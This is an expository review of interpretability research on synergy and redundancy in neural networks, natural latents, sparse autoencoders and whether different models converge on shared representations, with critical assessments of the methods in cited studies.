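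Differences in redundancy could also explain the order without any synergy, because a network can lose a head with little effect if other heads duplicate what it does. Removing heads both singly and in pairs would be more informative. If two sources carry copies of the same bit, removing one loses no information and removing both loses 1 bit. If the bit is instead the exclusive-or of the two sources, removing either one loses the full bit, so removing the other as well loses nothing more.

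Other researchers have found that they can remove many middle layers with little loss of performance, which seems to conflict with the claim that there is a critical core. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the tasks in those studies did not require the model to integrate much information.

In their last experiment, they trained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at a time, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning on MATH problems, training the most synergistic half gave better results than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the most redundant half (by about 5.0). With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

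Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, while supervised training promotes memorisation. The experiment gives limited support for that explanation because the two training methods used different datasets, the model was tested on the same kind of problem it had practised, and the choice of heads again favoured certain layers. But it does show that the scores can help predict where reinforcement learning will be effective in this model.

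Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence that the middle layers represent abstract patterns. They wrote sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. They trained a linear classifier on one vocabulary to identify the rule from what each layer adds to the activations, then tested it on the other vocabulary. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. This test uses the full activation vectors and identifies the shared concept without ΦID, but it does not show that the heads with high synergy scores encode the rule.

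### A redundancy result that depends on sample size

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) examined groups of three heads as well as pairs. The study recorded the positions each head attended to most in 500 GSM8K examples and calculated the entropies of these patterns. Every group of three in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama appeared redundant.

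The estimates seem to have reached their maximum. Nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer shared 6.215 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. This happens when each head's pattern is different for every example and so identifies it, as with finely graded activations. With 1,000 examples, the same heads could appear to share 6.908 nats.

This explanation also fits the GPT-2 result. If two heads each identified every example and a third had an entropy of 5.4 nats, their co-information would be 5.4 nats. The study reports about 5.403 for one group (with the opposite sign convention). The result is therefore weak evidence of what the heads represent.

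Bouchaffra also used the entropies to choose which heads to remove from GPT-2. Removing 20% of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. But if every pair of heads identifies the example, the score ranks the heads within a layer only by their individual entropies. The advantage over random removal may then come from removing heads whose attention varies little, so it does not confirm the redundancy measurements.

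### Images and text

Models that answer questions about images have two natural sources, the image and the text. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) averaged the activations of the image tokens and of the question tokens at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and used the model's score for the correct answer as the target. They reduced the dimensionality of these averages, transformed them with a normalising flow, and applied I_min under a Gaussian approximation.

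The final layer had 22.28 bits of information about the target, averaged over six question types. Of these, 18.05 were unique to the question tokens, 1.40 were unique to the image tokens, 1.55 were redundant and 1.28 were synergistic. Information unique to the image was highest in the first layers. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model translates visual information into its language representation and makes little use of synergy. They put synergy below 2% of the total, but their own values range from 2.5% to 11% across the question types.

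The totals are implausibly large, because under the Gaussian assumption, 22 bits about a single number would leave less than a ten-trillionth of its variance unexplained. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and rely on the overall pattern, which was very similar in LLaVA-1.6-7B. However, a bias in the method would also appear in a similar model.

Wu and colleagues' intervention was a better test. In LLaVA-1.6, they stopped the question tokens from attending to the image tokens in all 32 layers. If the question tokens normally contain translated visual information, blocking this attention should greatly reduce what they reveal about the answer. But the information unique to them fell by at most 3.3%, and it rose by up to 9.5% in three of the six question types. Wu and colleagues interpret the increases as the model compensating. They had predicted a rise in vision-unique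 information, synergy and the total, but all three rose clearly in only two question types. Another explanation is that the estimates respond very little to whether the question tokens have received any visual information.

*GeoPID* (2026) preserves the direction of the activations. It finds the main directions in which image and text activations vary, and measures redundancy along the image directions that align with the text ones. It measures synergy by comparing matched image-text pairs with mismatched ones. Researchers can inspect the directions behind a redundancy value, which they cannot do with output lengths. However, an aligned direction does not guarantee shared information. For example, the image tokens might encode the colour of a car while the text tokens encode a colour mentioned in the question, and both might use the same direction for "red".

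Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, use "synergy head" in a looser sense. They replace the image or text tokens with noise and measure how much the direction of a head's output changes. They call a head a synergy head if it responds to both inputs and neither clearly dominates. A head that only added a visual signal to a text signal could qualify, and they say explicitly that their score is not a true measure of synergy. They report that models invent details more often when the balance between image and text in these heads shifts. They also report that correcting the balance reduces these errors, which is useful for controlling a model whether or not the heads are synergistic.

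A decomposition can also leave out the internal activations. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a decomposition like BROJA, and *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) decomposes the information that the inputs provide about the model's predicted answers. The predicted answers have few possible values, which makes estimation easier, but the result cannot show where in the network the information is.

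### Earlier work on whole layers

Ehrlich and colleagues used PID in 2022 to measure how many neurons one has to read together to get information about an image's label. They called the average number "representational complexity":

C = Σ m(α) Π(α) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ;T)

The sum covers all the atoms Π(α) in the lattice, and m(α) is the number of neurons in the smallest group in the collection α. For the atom {1}{23}, m is 1, because neuron 1 alone is enough to obtain the information.

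In small classifiers of handwritten digits and photographs, whose neurons had only a few activation levels, complexity fell from one hidden layer to the next and during training, so the label became easier to read from a few neurons. This does not necessarily contradict the growth of a synergistic core during training, because the two measurements have different targets.

Ehrlich and colleagues used shared exclusions as their redundancy measure, and the choice affects the result:

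| System | Shared exclusions | BROJA | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-bit copy | 1.21 | 1 | 1.5 |
| XOR | 1.42 | 2 | 2 |

*Representational complexity, in neurons.*

Under the shared-exclusions measure, the exclusive-or has a complexity below 2, although neither source alone provides any information about the target. A fall in complexity during training is more convincing if it also appears under another measure.

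For larger layers, Ehrlich and colleagues had to sample or combine neurons. Gutknecht and colleagues' Shannon invariants, published in 2025, avoid both the lattice and the choice of redundancy measure, which makes them a good check on the other results. Gutknecht and colleagues calculated the invariants for several kinds of network and found that different architectures have distinctive profiles across their layers, which change during training. For two sources, the average degrees of redundancy and vulnerability add up to 2, and their difference depends only on the co-information. Two unconnected heads that never change have a value of 1 for both averages, so they would count as balanced rather than synergistic.

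In 2024, Alexandra Proca and colleagues studied small networks that learned cognitive tasks. Synergy increased as a network learned more varied tasks, and performance on tasks that combined several inputs depended heavily on the synergistic neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the networks more redundant, as one would expect, since it favors information that survives the loss of any particular neuron. The dropout result is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training themselves. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite this work as a precursor to their own.

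In a simpler experiment that required no decomposition, Vedant Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a random subset of a layer's neurons can do almost as well as the whole layer on new tasks. They called this "diffused redundancy". They randomly selected 20% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier that used only these neurons came within 5% of the accuracy of one that used the whole layer when sorting a different set of photographs into ten classes. The fraction of neurons needed depended on the new task and on how the network had been trained.

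This resembles the condition that the developers of natural latents wanted concepts such as "dog" to meet, that they should be recognisable from most small random samples of an object's parts. It also limits the redundancy error directly. If a classifier identifies one of ten labels from a group of neurons 85% of the time, the conditional entropy of the label given that group is at most 1.09 bits. But a random fifth of a layer may contain hundreds of neurons, which may reveal the label only in combination, so the result shows redundancy between groups, not between single neurons. It also does not show that the label is a natural latent, because the groups probably share much more than the label.

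*Skip-It?* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole layers of vision-language models, describing a layer as redundant if it has little unique information beyond the previous one. In a deterministic network, each layer's full state is a function of the previous layer's state, so it cannot add information about a target. Taken literally, the definition would therefore make every layer redundant. A practical version has to be based on what a decoder of limited power can read from each layer.

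### Information decomposition as a common framework

Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers use the word "synergy" for many different effects and need a shared definition. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They apply this to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI. Where a full decomposition is impractical, they would still use its concepts to interpret simpler measurements.

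The need for common terms is clear from the studies above:

| Study | Sources | Target | What counts as synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Output lengths of two heads | The next output lengths | Synergistic-to-synergistic atom |
| Wu and colleagues | Average image and question activations | Score for the correct answer | Remainder after subtracting the other atoms |
| *GeoPID* | Image and text activations | The model's decision | Gain from correctly matched pairs |
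| Qin and colleagues | Image and text tokens | A head's output | Response to both inputs |

The framework also leads to testable predictions. Some networks memorise their training data long before they suddenly learn to generalise, which researchers call grokking. Riedl and Rosas predict that information in these networks is mainly redundant during memorisation and becomes synergistic when the network generalises. The fall in representational complexity that Ehrlich and colleagues found goes in the opposite direction, although they did not study grokking.

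Their strongest claim is that synergy provides a precise test for emergence. One of their tests takes the current states of two parts as sources and the parts' joint future state as the target, then checks whether synergy is above zero. Two unconnected bits that never change form a two-bit copy, so they would pass this test under MMI and fail it under BROJA. Researchers therefore need to agree on a measure before the framework can settle whether such a system is emergent.

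Riedl and Rosas accept much of this, acknowledging that the theory does not specify which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use. They recommend checking results with at least two measures and comparing them with suitable baselines, and they warn that synergy in observed data does not establish a causal effect. The synergistic core study meets only some of these standards. It includes ablation tests and covers both heads and experts, but it reports no second measure and no baseline of non-interacting series.

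The framework is more reliable when one source carries almost no information about the target by itself. Redundancy must then be close to zero under every measure with non-negative atoms, so these measures agree on the synergy. Riedl and Rosas use this argument for questions that an AI system cannot answer alone and that people rarely answer alone. The same approach would work inside a network. If one attention head carries almost no information about the answer by itself but adds 0.5 bits when another head's output is known, nearly all of that 0.5 bits is synergistic under any such measure.

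## Searching trained models for shared concepts

Measuring how much information two heads or layers share does not show what that information is about. Locating a concept requires a candidate variable and a test of whether it is a natural latent. It also requires deciding where to look for the redundancy, because "redundantly represented" can mean three different things in a trained model.

### Redundancy in the input, in one model and across models

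The same information can appear in several parts of the input, several units of one model, or several separate models. The theory of natural latents is about the input, since Wentworth and Lorell take the observables to be parts of the environment, usually separated in time or space.

Suppose each photograph in a set shows a street by day or by night, and you can tell which from either half of the picture. There may be a car in the left half and, independently, another in the right half. If each of the three facts is a fair bit, this is the mixed system from earlier, and the natural latent of the two halves is daylight. Now suppose model 1 has one neuron that detects daylight and two that detect the car on the left, while model 2 has one neuron for each car.

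| Fact | Visible in both halves | In several neurons of model 1 | In both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Yes | No | No |
| Car on the left | No | Yes | Yes |
| Car on the right | No | No | No |

A search for what neurons or models have in common would find the car on the left, which is not a natural latent, and would miss daylight.

Model 2 does not contradict the translation theorem, which only covers models that contain a mediator. A network must contain one if it predicts one part of the input from another as well as possible. Let S be the internal state that the network computes from X₁ and uses to predict X₂. Since S depends only on X₁,

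I(X₁;X₂|S) = I(X₁;X₂) − I(S;X₂)

If S is as useful as X₁ for predicting X₂, the right-hand side is zero. S is then a mediator, so it determines every natural latent of the two parts. If S provides 0.1 bits less information about X₂ than X₁ does, it leaves at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about an exact natural latent. A classifier can do its task without capturing every natural latent. For example, Model 2 could count cars perfectly without representing daylight.

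*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the theorem to a network that has learned to predict the rolls of a biased die. If some activations mediate between the first 100 rolls and the next 100, they must encode the die's bias, though they may encode other things. If either set of rolls is enough to estimate some activations, the bias must determine them, though they may record only part of it, such as how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. Activations that meet both conditions contain the same information as the bias.

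The theorem therefore applies across different models, as long as they make the same predictions and contain mediators. It implies nothing about how many neurons carry a concept, because a single neuron can be a mediator. Dropout favors copying information across neurons, but it does so as much for information about the car on the left as for information about daylight.

### Which variables to use as observables

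Using two layers' activations, or two models' activations, for the same images as the observables gives a useless answer if the activations are finely graded. Each set of activations then identifies the image, whatever the network has learned, and knowing the image leaves no uncertainty about either set. The image's identity is therefore an exact natural latent.

Comparing activations at two positions in one layer can also be misleading. Attention moves information between positions, so the activations for one corner of an image may include information that comes only from the opposite corner. In that case, the network itself created the redundancy. In a language model, attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones.

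The safest observables are separate parts of the raw input, such as two patches of an image or two passages of a text. Activations can be used instead if the network computes each set from a different part alone.

### Resampling

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to construct a latent without any prior idea of the concept:

1. Take one sample of all the observables.
2. For each observable, draw a new value from its distribution given the original values of all the others.
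3. Use the collection of new values as the latent.

In the street example, redrawing the left half from the right half keeps the time of day but randomizes whether there is a car. Redrawing the right half from the left does the same. The new picture therefore carries 1 bit of information about the original, which is whether it was day or night.

With three or more observables, if some latent approximately satisfies mediation and strong redundancy, the resampled latent is guaranteed to do so too. Its errors are at most a weighted sum of the first latent's errors, with a weight of 9 on one kind and 7 on the other.

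The post tests this on 24 noisy measurements of one Gaussian variable, like readings from 24 thermometers whose typical error is half the usual variation in temperature. The strong redundancy error is 2.139 bits for the true temperature and 2.131 bits for the resampled readings. By the guarantee, no latent can have all its errors below about 0.13 bits. The redundancy errors are large because 24 readings together are much more accurate than one. Grouping the thermometers into two sets of 12 reduces the true temperature's redundancy error to 0.49 bits.

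For photographs, the second step is to fill in a missing patch from the rest of the picture, which image generators can do. But the result is another picture, and we would still have to work out what it has in common with the original. The new picture also reflects the statistics the generator learned, which may differ from those of real photographs.

When a reader asked how to find the natural latents in the language model Llama, one of the theory's developers replied that researchers would usually find a candidate by any means and then check whether it meets the conditions for a natural latent, rather than use resampling. Resampling would mainly help to show that no better latent exists, for example in an artificial environment designed for training a network.

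### Maximising shared information

Another approach is to search for the latent that carries the most information about the observables. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* showed that this minimises both kinds of error among latents that have the same entropy and are functions of the observables. According to the post, this should be easier to compute than the two conditions. The best entropy for the latent is unknown, so one would repeat the search for several values.

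The total correlation of several observables, TC(X), is zero only if they are all independent. For a latent that is a function of the observables, the amount of this dependence that it explains is

TC(X) − TC(X|Λ) = Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ) − H(Λ)

This is the idea behind correlation explanation (CorEx), which Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan introduced in 2014. CorEx gives the latent a small number of possible values and starts by assigning them to the samples at random. It then estimates how each observable relates to the latent, uses these relationships to update the assignments, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It doesn't need to estimate the joint distribution of all the observables, so it can handle many of them.

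The objective measures only mediation. In the street example, daylight explains 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The entire left half of the picture explains just as much, 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, even though it includes a car that the right half does not reveal. One therefore has to check redundancy separately or choose the smallest latent among those that explain the same amount.

### Correlated directions in two models

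Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can also find the directions in which two models' activations are most strongly correlated. Its main advantage is that it can find a shared signal even when that signal is weak, which Karakasis and Saad (2026) illustrate with mobile phones in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*. A phone near the boundary between two cells reaches both base stations weakly, while each station also receives much stronger signals from phones nearby. A method that looks for the strongest signals would discard the weak one, but CCA can find it because it is the only signal that both stations receive. CCA could similarly detect a concept shared by two models even if it accounts for little of their activity.

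Karakasis and Saad warn that a high correlation may come from the transformations rather than from anything the data share, especially if the method can choose from a rich class of transformations. Even linear combinations can produce such correlations when there are too few samples. Suppose two layers have 4,096 neurons each and we record their activations on 5,000 inputs. Even if all the activations are independent noise, CCA will find at least 4,096 + 4,096 − 4,999 = 3,193 pairs of directions with a correlation of exactly 1. We should therefore fit the directions on some inputs and measure their correlations on others.

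If both models see the same whole image, CCA finds what the models share, such as a car in the left half. To look for natural latents, one can instead give one model the left half of each image and the other model the right half. Any correlation that persists on new images must come from information present in both halves.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. A crosscoder does the same for several layers or models at once, so one feature can describe what they share. Both methods are popular for finding candidate shared concepts because people can often recognise what a feature responds to.

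However, a good reconstruction does not show that a model uses the features. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features*, a 2024 post, raises the possibility that sparse autoencoders recover features of the dataset rather than features the model uses. This would matter less in a search for natural latents, which are properties of the data's distribution, but it would undermine any claim that a recovered feature is a concept in the model.

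The evidence for trained dictionaries is also mixed. Korznikov (2026) found that random baselines were competitive with trained sparse autoencoders, and concluded that current ones do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested several feature-finding methods on text with labelled concepts, varying how strongly the concepts were correlated in the data used to find the features. It found that features that did not overlap were not necessarily independent. Sparse autoencoder features are therefore reasonable candidates to test, but the training objective has no term for mediation or redundancy.

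### A complete test

Suppose an image model has a feature that is on for dogs and off for cats, and the test pictures show each animal equally often. One could test whether the feature is a natural latent of the two sides of a picture as follows.

1. Cut each picture into a left and a right crop, with a gap between them so that they do not share edges. Compute the feature from the whole picture and record whether it is on.
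2. Estimate the redundancy errors. Train one decoder to predict the feature from the left crop and another to predict it from the right crop, and test both on new pictures. An accuracy of 95% limits the conditional entropy H(Λ|Xᵢ) to 0.29 bits, and 99% limits it to 0.08 bits.
3. Estimate the mediation error, I(X₁;X₂|Λ), which is how much the crops reveal about each other among pictures with the same feature value.
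4. Repeat the measurements on shuffled data, on untrained networks and on random directions in the trained network.
5. Change the feature inside the model and observe whether its answers change as expected.

The third step is currently infeasible for ordinary photographs. If a trained classifier can match a left-hand crop to its right-hand crop among several pictures with the same feature value, the mediation error is above zero. But if the classifier fails, the crops may still share information that it did not detect. Showing that the error is small would require ruling out every kind of dependence between thousands of pixels, and the estimators available for so many dimensions depend on strong assumptions.

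The mediation error is also likely to be large. Crops from two sides of a photograph share the lighting, the background and the colour of the fur, none of which the species explains. A latent with 1 bit of entropy can explain at most 1 bit of what the crops share, so if they share 10 bits, the mediation error is at least 9 bits. "Dog" would then be only one component of a natural latent, which would have to include everything the crops share.

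The redundancy result alone still implies that any model with an exact mediator between the crops must approximately encode the feature. This follows from the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent. If both decoders are 99% accurate, the mediator leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the feature.

Choosing different observables can remove the obstacle. For example, an experimenter can pick a species at random and then independently pick two photographs of that species. The photographs are independent given the species, so the mediation error is exactly zero. However, the experimenter's labels then create the dependence between the photographs that the latent explains. Soares objected to this circularity. The test would show only that a model has learned a concept that someone had already defined.

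#### Controls

Shuffling shows how much of an estimate is bias. Pairing each left crop with the right crop of another picture that has the same feature value makes the true mediation error zero, so any error estimated for these pairs is bias. The estimate for the real pairs is evidence of remaining dependence only to the extent that it exceeds this bias.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether the model had to learn a feature, but not whether the feature is natural. An untrained network may have a unit that responds to overall brightness, which both crops reveal. That unit could be as redundant as the dog feature, and brightness may well be part of a natural latent.

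#### Intervening on the feature

A decoder can find information that the model never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to test whether the model uses it, with the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think one location in the network holds the sum of the first two. We run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations at that location with those from a run whose first two inputs were 4 and 5. If we are right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

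To test the dog feature, one would transfer its value from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog. The model should then treat the animal as a cat, while its answers about the background should stay the same. Transferring a random direction of similar size should not have this effect. These results would show that the model uses the feature to identify the species, but they would not reduce the mediation error.

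### What researchers have tried

Very few experiments have tested natural latents in trained networks, and none appears to have measured all three errors for a feature inside one.

In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner called the lack of major experiments worrying, because Wentworth regarded the theory as mostly an empirical claim and had originally developed the mathematics to test it. He had begun this work more than three years earlier, and several times in 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that other interpretability research was already making progress on whether networks learn the same concepts.

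Wentworth replied that he ran experiments to find the right answers for himself, not to give others a defensible proof. He had done some simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits, but these tested information at a distance, not the later conditions. For the details he had not yet settled, it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing. This is a reasonable defence of delaying a large experiment, but it left the theory with little experimental support at the time.

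One of Wentworth's informal experiments came closer to a direct test. He took a small network that generates images and measured how different regions of an image respond to small changes in the network's input. Non-adjacent regions depended strongly on the same few directions of change and were otherwise largely independent. Two separately trained generators also roughly agreed on how a given image could change. Some of this is built into the design, since a generator produces every region from the same short list of numbers. Wentworth described the work as rough heuristic testing.

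The most ambitious attempt followed in late 2023 and early 2024. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would change natural latents inside a standard image generator. They hoped these latents would match human concepts, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. They deliberately tried the easiest approach at every step. The editor did not work very well, and they later considered the project a major mistake because they learned little from it. Wentworth thought the earlier experiment had worked about as well, but it had aimed only to move anything in the image in a natural way.

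This failure is weak evidence against the theory because the shortcuts may have caused it. The researchers also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluid mechanics, without notable results. *The Plan − 2025 Update* still treats how networks represent the structure of their environment as an open problem.

More recent work has mostly added theory. *Introduction*, which opens a 2026 series on Gaussian natural latents, says the hoped-for progression from theorems to predictions and experiments has mostly not happened. Another post in the series, *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, suggests testing whether shared concepts in neural networks lose components one at a time, as the Gaussian results predict, but does not report such a test.

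*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) used proper controls in a related search for high-level variables in a small network that had learned a divisibility task. The search did not specify the variables in advance. One discovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a known concept. Two other concepts had weaker matches, with scores of 0.55 and 0.32 on a related measure, while negative controls scored at most 0.14. The study had not yet tested whether changing the factors would control the network's output. It also did not use the natural latent conditions, but one could apply them to factors found this way.

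### Do different models converge?

Researchers have much more often studied whether different models represent the same inputs similarly. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models with different designs and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Huh and colleagues' main measure compares nearest neighbours in two models. For each input, it takes the ten other inputs that each model represents most similarly and counts how many appear on both lists. If three do, the overlap is 0.3. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models would have an average overlap of about 0.01. They found that the overlap grows as models get better at their tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but notes that this trend hardly appears with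 another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA).

CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Its usual version depends strongly on the size of the model. For two unrelated sets of noise with d neurons and N inputs, the score is about d/(N + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 neurons and 0.8 for 4,000.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for such effects by recalculating each measure with one model's inputs shuffled relative to the other's. After this correction, the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Models that process different kinds of data still agreed significantly on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

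*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. It connected all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible network of links and compared which links the models shared. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), this overlap increased with model size, but the trend was weaker when the links also had to have closely matching lengths. The claim that larger models increasingly relate the same inputs to each other is therefore better supported than the claim that they share a common geometry.

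The answer also depends on which differences between models one ignores. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the platonic hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies these differences. If one allows any linear transformation, a match on a finite sample can be almost trivial. If distances have to match exactly, models of different sizes will generally fail to match. The translation theorem is more permissive than either, because it allows any one-to-one recoding. A difference in geometry therefore doesn't count against natural latents, and a match found with a very flexible transformation is only weak evidence for them.

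Other studies compare individual features. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues found units that respond to the same parts of images in several vision models, including both classifiers and generators. Comparing units is more useful for locating concepts than an overall similarity score, because one can examine what each unit responds to. One could also apply the redundancy test to these units by checking whether separate crops of an image each predict a unit's response.

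### Shared data and shared architecture

Models may resemble each other because people build them in similar ways and train them on similar data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The average CKA was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialised ones, so training had made the models less similar by this measure. The remaining similarity, which the study attributes to shared architecture and the shared statistics of language, was concentrated in the layers before the models settled on an answer. It was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. A high CKA score is therefore not evidence of shared learned concepts. The result does not rule out such concepts, since two trained models could share many of them and still have a lower score than two random networks.

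*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models with the same general design, which read text in one direction, were more similar to each other, as measured by CKA, than to FLAN-T5's encoder, which reads in both directions. Design predicted similarity better than the source of the training data did. However, the nearest-neighbour measure did not separate the two groups, and models with a given design tend to be trained on particular kinds of data and tasks. According to the paper, the results are closer to an explanation based on shared training data than to a fully platonic one, but the question remains open.

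The translation theorem for natural latents assumes that two models make the same predictions about the same observables. Training on similar data is one way to bring that about, so shared data is not really a rival explanation for shared concepts. In reply to a question about *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, one of its authors noted that the models may learn from different sources, as long as they agree about the relevant part of the world. Shared data is a stronger objection to the claim that these concepts belong to the world itself. Photographs and text record what people chose to observe, with instruments that people designed, so models could converge on regularities in these records rather than in the world.

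The existing comparisons also do not distinguish natural latents from other shared information. Two models that both represented a car in the left half of a picture would agree on many nearest neighbours, even though the right half does not reveal the car. A better experiment would use generated scenes in which some facts are visible in every region and others in only one. One group of models would be trained to predict hidden regions, and another to classify the scenes by a fact visible in only one region. If the theory is right, good predictors with different designs should all represent the facts visible in every region, but the classifiers need not. Training the predictors on separate sets of scenes, each with its own artificial mark in one corner, would show which shared features depend on the dataset.
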